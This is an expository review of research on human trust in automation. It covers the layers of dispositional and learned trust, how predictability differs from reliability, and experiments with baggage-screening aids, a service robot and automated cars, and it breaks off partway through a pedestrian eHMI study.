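# Trust in one automated system and trust in automation generally: the effects of predictability and uncertainty

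## What trust in an automated system is, and its three layers

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors psychology, the study of how people work with machines. Automation is any technology that selects data, processes information, makes decisions or controls a physical process, such as an autopilot or a program that flags suspicious luggage. Psychologists began studying trust because people often use such machines badly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), one of the most influential reviews in the field, describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

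A person who meets a new machine already has some readiness to trust machines in general, and then forms a separate trust in this one by hearing about it and using it. Experiments on errors test which of the two changes when the machine gets something wrong. A finding that trust did not change is ambiguous. Trust may have been robust, or the participants may have met too little uncertainty to affect it, in which case a longer experiment, or one with a less predictable machine, would have shown a drop. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know which trust the researchers measured, how much uncertainty the participants faced, and of what kind.

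### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The definition requires both conditions. For example, a hypothetical ferry skipper, Ruth, has a new lookout aid that uses a camera and a program to mark other vessels on a screen. If she knew for certain that the aid would mark every vessel, she would have no need to trust it. And while the ferry was at its berth, a missed vessel would not harm her, so she might have an opinion of the aid but would not be depending on it.

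Lee and See observe that in organisations, too, trust matters less where work is stable and procedures settle most things, and more where nobody can fully understand or supervise what they depend on. The idea of vulnerability in the definition comes from research on trust between people, above all Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 account of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. An experiment therefore reproduces only a weak version of the situation the definition describes if participants lose nothing when the machine errs, or hardly ever see it err.

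Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. They hold that trust presupposes good will or a sense of commitment in the one trusted, so people only rely on a machine, as they do on a chair. McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, reply that much of the trust between people concerns competence. A patient who trusts a brain surgeon mostly counts on the surgeon's skill, since nearly every surgeon means well, and a machine can have capabilities without having a will. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, leave the philosophical question open but note that participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This ordinary usage is probably enough to justify speaking of trust in research on how people respond to a machine's errors.

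Reliance means acting on a system's output or letting the system act. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so reliance also depends on other things. Ruth may trust the aid but leave it off because looking out of the window is quicker, or distrust it but use it because she has three other jobs to do. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, a 2022 paper, notes that operators with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they do not trust it.

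Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, compared trust in automation with use of it among 17 active-duty military aviators. Each aviator completed four trials of a simulated cockpit task with automation available for four subtasks, and the automation worked correctly either 70% or 90% of the time. The researchers measured general trust with one questionnaire, trust in this system with another, and use of the automation from the aviators' behaviour. Aviators with higher general trust reported higher trust in the system (p = .047), but neither score predicted how much they used it. They followed prompts to engage the automation more often when their workload was higher. These results are a reason for caution about inferring trust from behaviour, but 17 people are too few to establish that trust has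 no effect on use, and the link between the two questionnaires only just passes the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

Other work finds that trust and reliance are only loosely correlated. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of people supervising a robot, reliance rose with trust on average. Yet people with low trust still reported some willingness to rely on the robot, and their answers varied more than those of people with high trust. Everett and colleagues describe mismatches in both directions. Some people say they trust an AI system but never use it. In a cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements about equally after advice from either.

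Not all researchers use the words this way. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023), a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, found that researchers had treated trust as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, a feeling of confidence or reliance itself. So a report that people still "trusted" a machine after it made errors may only mean that they kept using it.

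Lee and See argue that trust governs reliance most strongly when the automation is too complex for the user to understand completely and when situations arise that no procedure covers. In daylight, Ruth can check a marked vessel against the view from the bridge, so she hardly needs trust to decide what to do. If the aid combined radar, camera and traffic data by a method she could not follow, her decision would depend more on how much she trusted it.

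### The three layers

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, tried to organise the experimental findings. They searched for research published between January 2002 and June 2013 and kept only experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal and researchers related trust, or a behaviour connected with trust, to another variable. That left 101 papers containing 127 studies. Hoff and Bashir concluded that trust varies in three layers, which they named dispositional, situational and learned. Part of the evidence for this model concerns reliance, because the selection criteria allowed behavioural measures. They also concluded that the link between trust and reliance is stronger in some environments than in others.

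Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or the circumstances. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, trace it to the older idea that some people trust other people more readily than others do. Hoff and Bashir list age, gender, culture and personality as its factors. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) cites findings that Mexican citizens were more likely than US citizens to trust automated decision aids, and that extroverts trust automation more readily and neurotic people less readily. The evidence for age and gender seems weaker. Everett and colleagues report that meta-analyses find inconsistent effects of both, or none, possibly because the effects depend on the machine. For example, women trusted a robot police officer more than men did,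 but among older adults, men trusted assistive robots more than women did.

Being ready to trust is different from being gullible. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers noticed 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that this is because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

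Situational trust depends on present circumstances. Some are external to the user, such as task difficulty, workload and risk. Others are the user's own mood, attention, self-confidence and expertise in the subject, which can change over time or from task to task.

Hoff and Bashir divide learned trust, which concerns a particular system, into initial and dynamic learned trust. Initial learned trust exists before the first use. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to programming tools, lists its sources as experience with similar systems, brand reputation and knowledge of the technology. Dynamic learned trust changes during use, mainly in response to how well the system performs. The system's design, such as its appearance or communication style, matters in this model only so far as users think it affects performance. Dynamic learned trust is also part of a feedback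 loop, in which the performance users see changes their trust, their trust changes how they rely on the system, and their reliance affects what they see next.

Ruth has always been inclined to trust machines, and would score high on the questionnaires about technology in general that researchers use to measure dispositional trust. When her company announces the lookout aid, she recognizes the maker, whose radar set served her well for years. But a colleague on another route has complained of false alarms. Before using the aid, she therefore has an initial learned trust in it that is somewhat above the middle.

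On the first morning, her dynamic learned trust starts at that level, since she has nothing else to go on. In the second week the aid marks a kayak she had missed, and her trust rises. A few days later it fails to mark a dinghy, and her trust falls, though not to where it began. On Saturday there is a regatta in the harbour and a school party on board. The aid is the same as on Friday, but the stakes are higher and Ruth is tired, so she trusts it less at that moment. She may still look at the screen more than usual, because she has too much to watch. By the end of the season her trust in this aid has changed a lot, though her general view of machines may not have changed at all.

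The layers are less distinct than the story suggests. Suppose the aid missed the dinghy in low sun, and Ruth now trusts it less whenever the sun is low. That could be situational trust, because it depends on the light, or learned trust, because it came from experience. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, consider this unclear boundary a fault in the model, and say that researchers who use the two terms interchangeably have confused the literature. They regroup the layers into expectations, which cover dispositional and initial learned trust, and calibration, which covers all the trust that develops as a person uses the system in different situations. This puts the main boundary at first use, which an experimenter can observe. But it also groups Ruth's lifelong attitude to machines with a rumour she heard last month, even though a machine's errors could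 well affect one and not the other.

### General trust, specific trust and the class in between

General trust, a lasting tendency to trust automation, is the dispositional layer. Specific trust, or trust in one particular system, is mostly the learned layer, which is first initial and then dynamic. Situational trust is also specific, since it is trust in one machine at a given moment, but it can change while the user's opinion of the machine stays the same.

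General trust may set the level of specific trust at the beginning. Lee and See report from research on human relationships that a person's predisposition to trust matters most when the situation is ambiguous and less as the relationship goes on. They also cite work on trust between people that found no reliable relationship between general and specific trust. If the same holds for machines, an experimenter who measures one cannot infer the other from it. Lee and See add that general and specific trust may differ only in level of detail, rather than as a fixed trait differs from a passing state.

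People hold attitudes toward kinds of machine, such as self-driving cars, medical software or AI, a level between machines in general and one particular machine. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people around the world in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in human resources. Hoff and Bashir's layers have no obvious place for such attitudes. Ruth's trust in lookout aids as a kind looks dispositional, because she brings it to every lookout aid and it belongs to her rather than to any product. It also looks like initial learned trust, because it comes from experience with similar systems, which is one source of initial learned trust in the model. Pak et al. (2017) make a related complaint in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that existing models, including Hoff and Bashir's,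 deal with the domain of a technology only tacitly.

McKnight and colleagues divide trust in technology differently. Their 2009 conference paper proposed three kinds, with questionnaire items for each, and *Trust in a specific technology* (McKnight, Carter and colleagues, 2011) later tested the measures. The items below come from the 2009 paper, whose 148 respondents were students using a database tool called Oracle Developer. "DBMS" stands for database management system.

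| Kind of trust | Sample item | Nearest of the three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust general technology | "A large majority of technologies are excellent." | Dispositional |
| Institution-based trust in technology | "I am totally comfortable working with DBMS products." | None exactly |
| Trust in a specific technology | "Oracle Developer is not going to fail me." | Learned, initial or dynamic |

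The middle row has two parts. One is comfort with a product's general type of technology, which McKnight and colleagues call situational normality. This has little to do with situational trust in Hoff and Bashir's sense. The other is confidence in the guarantees, contracts and support that surround products of that type. In McKnight and colleagues' model, propensity to trust technology contributes to institution-based trust, which contributes to trust in the specific product. Propensity also has some direct effect on beliefs about the product.

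This division has a clear advantage for studying errors. Suppose a lookout aid on another company's ferry causes a collision, and Ruth becomes warier of her own. Under Hoff and Bashir's scheme, one could describe the change as a fall in dispositional trust, which would be surprising because dispositional trust is a lasting tendency, or as a fall in learned trust, which would be odd because her own aid has done nothing new. It is simpler to say that her trust in such aids as a class fell, which lowered her trust in her own. McKnight and colleagues also describe propensity to trust as an individual difference that can change, not as a fixed trait. So a finding that general trust did not change after an error would be informative under their scheme, whereas Hoff and Bashir's definition of dispositional trust more or less leads one to expect it.

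### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is the share of cases in which a system performs correctly. Predictability is how well a user can foresee what it will do, including when it will fail. The literature often treats the two as one. Lee and See list both under "performance", one of three kinds of information they think trust is based on (the others are how a system works and what its designers intended it for). McKnight and colleagues go further by combining them in a six-item measure of belief in a product's reliability, with items such as that it is "extremely dependable" and that it "behaves in a predictable way". Their students answered the six items very consistently (Cronbach's alpha was .95, out of a maximum of 1). This is unsurprising for ordinary software, which people may find both dependable and predictable, but it is a poor guide to machines that fail in a pattern.

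Two hypothetical versions of Ruth's aid are used on the same 100 crossings, 20 of them in fog. A crossing counts as a failure if the aid misses a vessel or marks one that is not there. The fog-blind version fails on all 20 foggy crossings and no others. The erratic version also fails on 20 crossings, but at random, with no connection to the weather or anything else Ruth can observe. Both versions are 80% reliable.

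If Ruth knows about the fog, she can foresee what the fog-blind aid will do on all 100 crossings. With the erratic aid, her best strategy is to expect it to be right every time. Her forecasts are then correct on 80 crossings, but she foresees none of the failures. If she instead picks one crossing in five at random and expects a failure there, her forecasts will be correct on only about 68 crossings in a hundred (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68).

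This difference affects how she can safely use each aid. She can rely on the fog-blind aid's screen for 80 crossings, keep her own watch for the other 20, and never act on a wrong screen. With the erratic aid, she must either accept 20 failures or keep her own watch on all 100 crossings, in which case the aid saves her no work.

It also affects what good calibration means, the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. For the erratic aid, trust at a steady 80% is about right. For the fog-blind aid, the same trust is right on average but wrong on every crossing, because it is too low in clear weather and too high in fog. Ruth needs what Lee and See call temporal specificity, trust that follows the machine's capability from moment to moment. One overall rating at the end of a session cannot measure this, because a person who knows when to look out of the window and a person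 who doesn't could both answer "80%".

Predictability, as discussed so far, depends on the machine and on what its user knows. Perceived predictability is how well the user feels able to foresee what the machine will do, and it has its own questionnaire scale. The two can differ, since Ruth could feel sure that she had found a pattern in the erratic aid's failures when there was none.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

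The two aids also leave Ruth with different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the system or its surroundings, so it remains however long one observes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too little, and more observation reduces it.

At first, Ruth doesn't know how often the erratic aid fails or whether it will fail on her next crossing. Watching it helps her estimate the failure rate. The standard error of her estimate after n crossings is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / n, or about 13 percentage points after ten crossings, 4 after a hundred and 0.4 after ten thousand. After ten thousand crossings she knows the rate almost exactly, but the chance of a failure on the next crossing is still one in five.

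With the fog-blind aid, once Ruth can see the weather, her uncertainty is entirely epistemic, and the right experience can remove it quickly. If two of her first ten crossings are in fog, the fog-blind aid will always fail on those two and no others. The erratic aid has a probability of 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 1 in 149, of producing the same record. Ten such crossings are therefore nearly enough to tell her which aid she has.

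The ten crossings are enough only because two of them were foggy. If all ten had been in sunshine, the fog-blind aid would not have failed once, and Ruth could not have distinguished it from a perfect one. A thousand more sunny crossings would not help. Even the erratic aid has about one chance in nine of getting through ten crossings without a failure (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), so a short trial can also miss aleatory uncertainty, though a longer one will reveal it.

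The line between the two kinds depends partly on what the user can observe. On a night when Ruth cannot see the fog bank ahead, the fog-blind aid's failures seem random to her. An engineer who opened up the erratic aid might find a loose cable, and could then foresee failures that had seemed random to Ruth.

For similar reasons, Walker and colleagues recommend that researchers measure a driver's experience with an automated car by the number of distinct situations met, not by hours or kilometres. They discuss a road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, for the first time. The drivers read the relevant section of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell much. But limitations that drivers did not meet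 on the road tended to drop out of their understanding of the system. The drivers had met various bends, speeds and kinds of weather, so their trust had some basis. With the limitations they never met, however, they were in Ruth's position at the end of July, and nobody could have inferred from their steady trust ratings how they would respond to the first fog.

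## A baggage scanner and a service robot: how general trust shapes trust in one machine

If general trust sets a person's initial trust in a particular machine, its influence should be strongest before the person uses the machine and weaker afterwards. Merritt and Ilgen tested something close to this in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008). They asked 255 students to search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automatic aid. The students answered the same six questions about their trust in the aid before and after using it.

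Merritt and Ilgen argue that the six questions measured two kinds of trust. Before use, the students had no history with the aid, so their answers mainly reflected a disposition to trust machines. Afterwards, their answers reflected what they had seen the aid do, which Merritt and Ilgen call history-based trust. Their evidence is that the early and late answers were related to other variables in different ways, even though the questions were worded identically. According to the summary of this result in *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020), dispositional trust influenced how trustworthy people found the automation before they used it, but not after extended exposure.

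### Inside the baggage task

*The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (Drzakowski, 2005) describes a very similar experiment in detail. It is a master's thesis from the university where Merritt took her doctorate, and its 253 participants may overlap with those of the 2008 paper, so it is safer to treat it as a more detailed account of the same research than as independent confirmation.

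Participants had 20 minutes to decide which bags to search and which to clear, and 30% of the bags held a gun or a knife. They gained 100 points for finding a weapon and lost 100 for missing one. They gained 25 for clearing a harmless bag, lost 25 for searching one, and lost another 10 for every minute that passed. The top scorer in each condition won $50, so bad advice could lose a participant a small prize.

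One version of the aid was right on about 85% of bags and never broke down. The other was right on about 65%, produced an error message on about a quarter of bags, and came with a warning that it might give different advice if it scanned the same bag twice. Accuracy, dependability and consistency all changed together, so the experiment cannot show what predictability alone does to trust.

Drzakowski measured general trust in automation at the start of the session. General trust correlated .23 with trust in the aid just before the task and roughly zero with trust in the aid afterwards. With 253 people, a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the trust questions after the task were longer and worded differently, which may explain some of the fall. The 2008 paper avoids this problem by repeating its six items.

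A correlation of .23 means general trust accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust before use. Before giving those ratings, participants had read a description of the aid, including its accuracy, and watched it work for a minute. Trust in the two versions already differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. (The thesis lists the higher average under the less accurate aid, perhaps because of a labelling error.) If the 2008 participants had a similar introduction, "dispositional trust" is a slightly misleading name for their early ratings, which are closer to what Hoff and Bashir call initial learned trust, to which a person's disposition contributes modestly.

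Merritt and Ilgen also asked the students how they perceived the aid. Perceptions differed even when the aid's actual characteristics were the same, and these perceptions explained an additional 52% of the variance in trust beyond those characteristics. So two people can watch a machine make the same mistakes, form different opinions of its competence, and trust it accordingly. But the figure probably overstates the role of perception. In the thesis, the trust questions include "I find the AWD [Automatic Weapons Detector] very predictable" and one about its competence, and the perception questions cover both traits again. If the 2008 questions overlapped in this way, the 52% partly reflects people giving similar answers to similar questions.

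In Drzakowski's thesis, participants rarely consulted the aid when doing so was optional, and 18 never did. Drzakowski therefore made the aid run automatically on every bag for half the sample. Trust before the task correlated .52 with trust after it among people who could ignore the aid, but only .35 among people who could not. With about 126 people in each group, the difference could be chance, but it is what we would expect if trust stays near its starting level mainly when people see little of the machine.

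### The service robot

Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, separately measured propensity to trust automation, initial learned trust and dynamic learned trust. Their participants met TIAGo, a humanoid household robot on a wheeled base, for the first time. After a short demonstration, they filled in questionnaires about their general trust in automated technology, their attitude toward robots, their current anxiety and their trust in this robot. Under an operator's remote control, the robot then drove toward them from 3.7 metres away, and they said "stop" when they began to feel uncomfortable. They rated their trust, immediately went through a second approach, and rated their trust again.

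The study's final sample was 28 people. The correlations with trust in the robot were as follows.

| Measured before the first approach | Initial trust | Trust after first approach | Trust after second approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | .42 | .40 | .20 |
| Negative attitude toward robots | −.47 | −.58 | −.57 |
| Anxiety | −.59 | −.36 | −.31 |

Miller and colleagues claim that general trust affects later trust through initial trust, a pattern statisticians call mediation. On this account, people with a higher propensity to trust automation begin with more trust in the robot. Among people with equal propensity, those who begin with more trust in the robot also trust it more after the first approach. Propensity has little further effect once the analysis controls for initial trust.

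The published correlations and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the effects. All the trust scales run from 1 to 7. A person one point higher in propensity starts with about 0.33 of a point more trust in the robot (0.42 × 0.96 / 1.21). Among people of equal propensity, an extra point of initial trust goes with about 0.59 of a point more trust after the first approach. The indirect effect is therefore about 0.20 of a point (0.33 × 0.59), out of a total effect of about 0.25. Miller and colleagues report a smaller indirect effect, b = 0.138 (p = .048, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.31). They describe the mediation as full, but in a sample this small a direct effect could easily exist without reaching significance.

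By the second approach, propensity no longer predicted trust significantly. This resembles the baggage result but is weaker evidence. With 28 people, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .20 runs from about −.19 to .53, so the true correlation might not have fallen.

The order of measurement supports one part of the causal explanation. Participants rated their initial trust before the robot approached them, so their later trust cannot have caused it. But they rated their propensity and initial trust in the same sitting, after the demonstration, so liking the robot may have made them feel more favourable toward automation generally. A cheerful mood, or a habit of choosing high numbers, could also raise all three scores. The researchers did not assign anyone to a level of propensity or initial trust, so their analysis cannot exclude these explanations. The analysis could still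 have counted against the theory by showing that propensity and initial trust were unrelated.

The same problem affects a second mediation claim, that people with a low propensity to trust have less trust in the robot because it makes them anxious (b = 0.159, interval 0.02 to 0.39). They may instead have been anxious because they distrusted it. A stronger design would measure propensity weeks in advance, then randomly give people a reassuring or a worrying introduction to the robot. This would test whether initial trust changes later trust, but propensity itself cannot be randomly assigned because it is a lifelong disposition.

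The study provides little evidence about how errors affect trust. Average trust rose from 5.10 before the first approach to 5.34 and then 5.54, as one would expect when a robot works properly. Miller and colleagues excluded six of the 34 original participants, three because of technical problems with the robot, so the people most likely to have seen it fail are not in the results. Participants also let the robot come closer the second time, stopping it at an average of 19 centimetres instead of 35. But neither distance was significantly related to any measure of trust, another case in which attitude and behaviour did not correspond.

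Negative attitudes toward robots were still strongly related to trust after the second approach, when the influence of propensity seemed to be fading. These attitudes concern robots in particular, while propensity concerns automation as a whole. So as people gain experience with one robot, their general view of automation may lose influence on their trust in it sooner than their view of robots does.

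### How researchers measure general trust

Most questionnaires ask people how much they agree with broad statements. Miller and colleagues used four, including "I usually trust automated technology until there is a reason not to." *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* uses six, one of which is "My tendency to trust machines is high". It measures trust in people separately, with a nearly identical statement about trusting others.

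Drzakowski used an older instrument, the Automation-Induced Complacency Potential Rating Scale of 1993, whose items concern particular machines. One item is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller", and others concern library card catalogues and programming a video recorder. Such items date quickly, and the answers reflect experience of banks and libraries as well as general trust. In the thesis, answers were not very consistent across the scale's items (Cronbach's alpha was .65, against .88 for trust in the aid before use). Such inconsistency weakens correlations, and the usual correction would raise the correlation of .23 to about .30.

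Some questions about trust are hard to answer without a particular machine in mind. In *Towards the development of an Inter-Cultural Scale to Measure Trust in Automation*, Chien, Semnani-Azad and colleagues gave 110 items to 45 people and let them mark any that lacked enough information to answer. Mainly on this basis, they classed 70 items as suitable for automation generally and 40 as needing a specific system. They then had 65 people answer items about automation in general and about satellite navigation. Five factors accounted for 52.4% of the variation in the general answers and 70.2% in the answers about satellite navigation. The general figure may be lower because respondents had different machines in mind when they answered about "automation", though 65 people are too few for a reliable analysis of so many items.

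Scales about trust in people, technology and automation are not interchangeable. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) compared propensity to trust people with propensity to trust automated technology in an online study of 669 participants. The automation scale was more strongly related to outcomes involving technology. The paper also cites a 2021 study in which trust in people predicted general trust in automation, but general trust in automation was more strongly related to trust in a particular system. A generally trusting person is therefore somewhat more likely to trust machines, but asking about machines directly predicts that trust better.

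Scales about technology fall between the two. McKnight and colleagues' items, for example, cover ordinary software as well as machines that act on their own. Miller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people more inclined to trust technology in general also held more trusting beliefs about a service robot. Gibson and colleagues cite work by Jessup and others showing that items more specific to the context predicted trust in automation better than more general ones did. This suggests that an automation scale should usually predict trust in an automated system better than a technology scale does, and that a robot scale should do better still when the system is a robot.

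The robot study fits this ranking fairly well. Propensity to trust automation and negative attitudes toward robots together explained about 30% of the variance in initial trust, with attitudes contributing slightly more (β = −.41) than propensity (β = .35). But we want more from such a scale than accurate prediction. A questionnaire about humanoid household robots that drive toward people would probably predict trust in TIAGo very well, because it would measure almost the same thing, though we would learn little from it about general trust.

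### The perfect automation schema

The perfect automation schema is the belief that automation performs perfectly or nearly so. A person can be ready to trust machines without holding this belief. Its two proposed components are high expectations of automation's performance and all-or-nothing thinking, the belief that a machine either works properly or is useless. *Trusting Robocop* treats the schema as a lasting trait, like propensity to trust. Researchers have proposed that people who hold the schema trust machines more at first but lose more trust after an error, because the error contradicts their belief.

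The two components can have different effects. Suppose two of Ruth's colleagues on the ferries, Tom and Ana, both expect the lookout aid to be right on 96.6% of crossings. Tom thinks a machine either works or is broken. He sees a 95% chance that the aid works, in which case it will be right 99% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is broken, in which case it will be right only half the time. Ana thinks a machine's reliability can fall anywhere on a range, and she holds her estimate as firmly as if it came from 29 past crossings, with the aid right on 28 of them.

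The aid then makes one error. Tom's estimate of the probability that it is broken rises from 5% to 72% (0.025 / 0.0345), and he now expects it to be right on only 63% of crossings. Ana's estimate of its accuracy falls to 28 out of 30, or 93%. Both had equally high expectations before the error, but Tom's fell ten times as far. If Ana had expected only 60% and given that estimate the same weight, the error would have lowered it by 2 percentage points instead of 3. High expectations therefore explain little of Tom's larger loss, which comes almost entirely from his all-or-nothing thinking.

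Merritt and colleagues, who published a questionnaire for the perfect automation schema in 2015, had participants use imperfect aids and report their trust. All-or-nothing thinking was associated with larger losses of trust after errors, but high expectations were not. The two components were only weakly correlated, so they may not form a single schema. However, Chung and Yang (2024) found that high expectations were among seven traits that differed between people with different patterns of trust change, so expectations may matter in some other way.

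Another baggage experiment, *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), had 225 participants search 200 X-ray images to test whether people who expect automation to be trustworthy adjust their trust better when its capabilities change. Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, reports that these people were more sensitive to improvements in reliability, but that their expectations could hinder them when reliability seemed to fall.

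Alarcon's own research tested reactions to failure in a game, with 953 participants online and 204 in person. Participants lent money to a partner, described as a human or a robot, who ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes and then returned some of the money. In two later rounds, the partner might play badly, break a promise about repayment, or collect boxes that benefited only itself. The repayment was equally poor in each case, so only the apparent reason differed. Perceived trustworthiness fell more for robots than for humans, and it fell much more after poor performance than after selfishness or broken promises.

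That supports the idea that people judge machines' mistakes harshly, but it does not show that belief in perfect automation is the cause. Alarcon's more direct finding is that scores on the schema predicted how participants' view of the partner's benevolence changed after a failure. Benevolence means having the other person's interests at heart, whereas the original claim was about performance errors.

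Gibson and colleagues used a smaller version of the game and found no sign that people judged a robot more harshly than a person. Their 49 students played with either a person or Nao, a small humanoid robot. The partner kept its promises for three rounds, then broke them in the next two. Trust fell by about 1.06 points on the rating scale after the first broken promise, with no significant difference between human and robot. Gibson and colleagues point out that the schema would predict a steeper fall for the robot. But the study is a weak test of the schema, because they did not measure it and a broken promise is not a malfunction. They had also told participants that the robot behaved in a self-preserving way, which gave it an excuse.

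Their experiment suggests that general trust can soften the effect of a failure. Each extra point on a scale of trust in people reduced the fall in trust by about 0.54 of a point. However, the result only just reached significance, it was one of many that Gibson and colleagues tested, and another scale of trust in people showed no effect. If the effect is real, it would explain why trusting people are not always the most disappointed. Someone who expects most partners to behave well can treat one failure as an exception, whereas Tom treats it as proof that the machine is broken.

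The claim about the schema therefore seems to hold more narrowly than its name suggests, for people who think in all-or-nothing terms. Their reaction in an experiment may also depend on what the researchers tell them. Drzakowski's participants knew before they started that their aid would judge either 85% or 65% of bags correctly, so even someone like Tom would have had less reason to conclude from one wrong answer that the aid was broken.

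## Automated cars that make mistakes: which trust falls and which holds

Automated driving is a harder test of trust than searching bags, because a mistake could injure the person relying on the system. Two experiments at Ulm University in Germany, published together in 2019, tracked people's trust in an automated car from before they first used it to the end of a simulated motorway drive. The car could overtake by itself. Sometimes it reached the limits of what it could handle and, as designed, prompted the driver to take over. A malfunction, however, was a sudden fault in conditions the car should have handled. It set off a warning, and the car slowed and stopped at the roadside.

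### One malfunction on a simulated motorway

The first experiment had 31 participants, with an average age of 24. They played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove, competing for a prize, and an accident would have reset their score to zero. For 16 of them, chosen at random, the car malfunctioned instead of overtaking for the fourth time. These were their average ratings of trust in the car, on a scale from 1 to 7.

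| Point in the session | No malfunction | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Before any use | 4.61 | 4.58 |
| After practice | 4.88 | 5.04 |
| First manoeuvre | 5.09 | 5.09 |
| Second manoeuvre | 5.51 | 5.53 |
| First request to take over | 5.21 | 5.35 |
| Third manoeuvre | 5.33 | 5.69 |
| Fourth manoeuvre, or malfunction | 5.22 | 5.06 |
| Fifth manoeuvre | 5.49 | 5.74 |
| Sixth manoeuvre | 5.64 | 5.84 |
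| Seventh manoeuvre | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| Second request to take over | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Automation back in control | 5.02 | 5.50 |

Among people who had no malfunction, trust rose by 0.84 of a point between the end of practice and the seventh manoeuvre (p = .005). The first request to take over lowered the average for all 31 participants from 5.52 to 5.28, but the average returned to 5.52 one manoeuvre later. The malfunction lowered trust by 0.63 of a point, and one trouble-free manoeuvre again restored it (p = .001 for the dip and recovery).

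The questionnaire may account for a little of that fall, because at that point participants answered a longer version of the trust scale, along with questions about the car's reliability, predictability and competence. Trust also fell by 0.11 in the group whose car had just overtaken normally. Subtracting that 0.11 leaves a fall of about half a point due to the malfunction.

The Ulm researchers concluded that one malfunction does no lasting damage to trust, since the two groups did not differ significantly after the seventh manoeuvre. But the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 0.4 of a point less trust in the malfunction group to 1.0 more, so a modest lasting loss is still possible. After the second request to take over, trust dropped in both groups and was lower still at the final rating (p = .007 in each). Participants may have excused one request as an exception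 but seen two as a pattern. With only one more rating after that drop, we can't tell whether trust would have recovered later.

The second experiment had 47 participants and no requests to take over. About half learned in a briefing that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors. The briefing also described how the car would then stop, and these participants experienced one such stop during practice. The others heard only that a malfunction would trigger a safe mode.

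Among the 11 people who had a malfunction without being told about it in advance, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13, then rose to 5.55 after the next manoeuvre. Among the 12 who had a malfunction and were told in advance, trust went from 5.75 to 5.67 and then to 5.83. That dip was small enough to be due to chance. Being told about the fault did not significantly lower trust before the drive (5.19 for those who were told, 5.33 for those who were not).

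This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested for a dip in each group separately. A significant dip in one small group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) does offer some support. People who had practised interactively beforehand trusted the car more after its first failure than people who had only watched a video or had no preparation. Their trust did not change significantly between the first failure and the last.

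The explanation was probably the useful part of the briefing. Everyone in the first Ulm experiment had also experienced a malfunction in practice, but without being told the reason, and their trust still fell when it happened again. A driver who knows about glare is somewhat like Ruth once she knows that her lookout aid fails in fog. The driver has less epistemic uncertainty about the fault, even if she can't predict which truck will cause it, and she knows what is happening when the car stops.

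### Signals that contradict the car

Trust has a good chance to recover when a car makes a single harmless stop and then drives smoothly. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, studied repeated failures instead. An eHMI, or external human–machine interface, is a display on the outside of a car that signals to people nearby. Here it was a strip of light in the windscreen. A steady light meant the car was driving itself, and a sweeping light meant it would give way.

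The 36 participants, 19 aged 18 to 40 and 17 aged 65 or over, watched videos on a monitor. They imagined that they were about to walk across an empty parking space as the car approached at 15 km/h. In the first 18 clips, the light always matched the car's movements. In the next 18, it was wrong six times. Three times it signalled that the car would give way, but the car drove straight past. The other three times it stayed steady while the car turned into the space. Nobody had warned the participants about faults.

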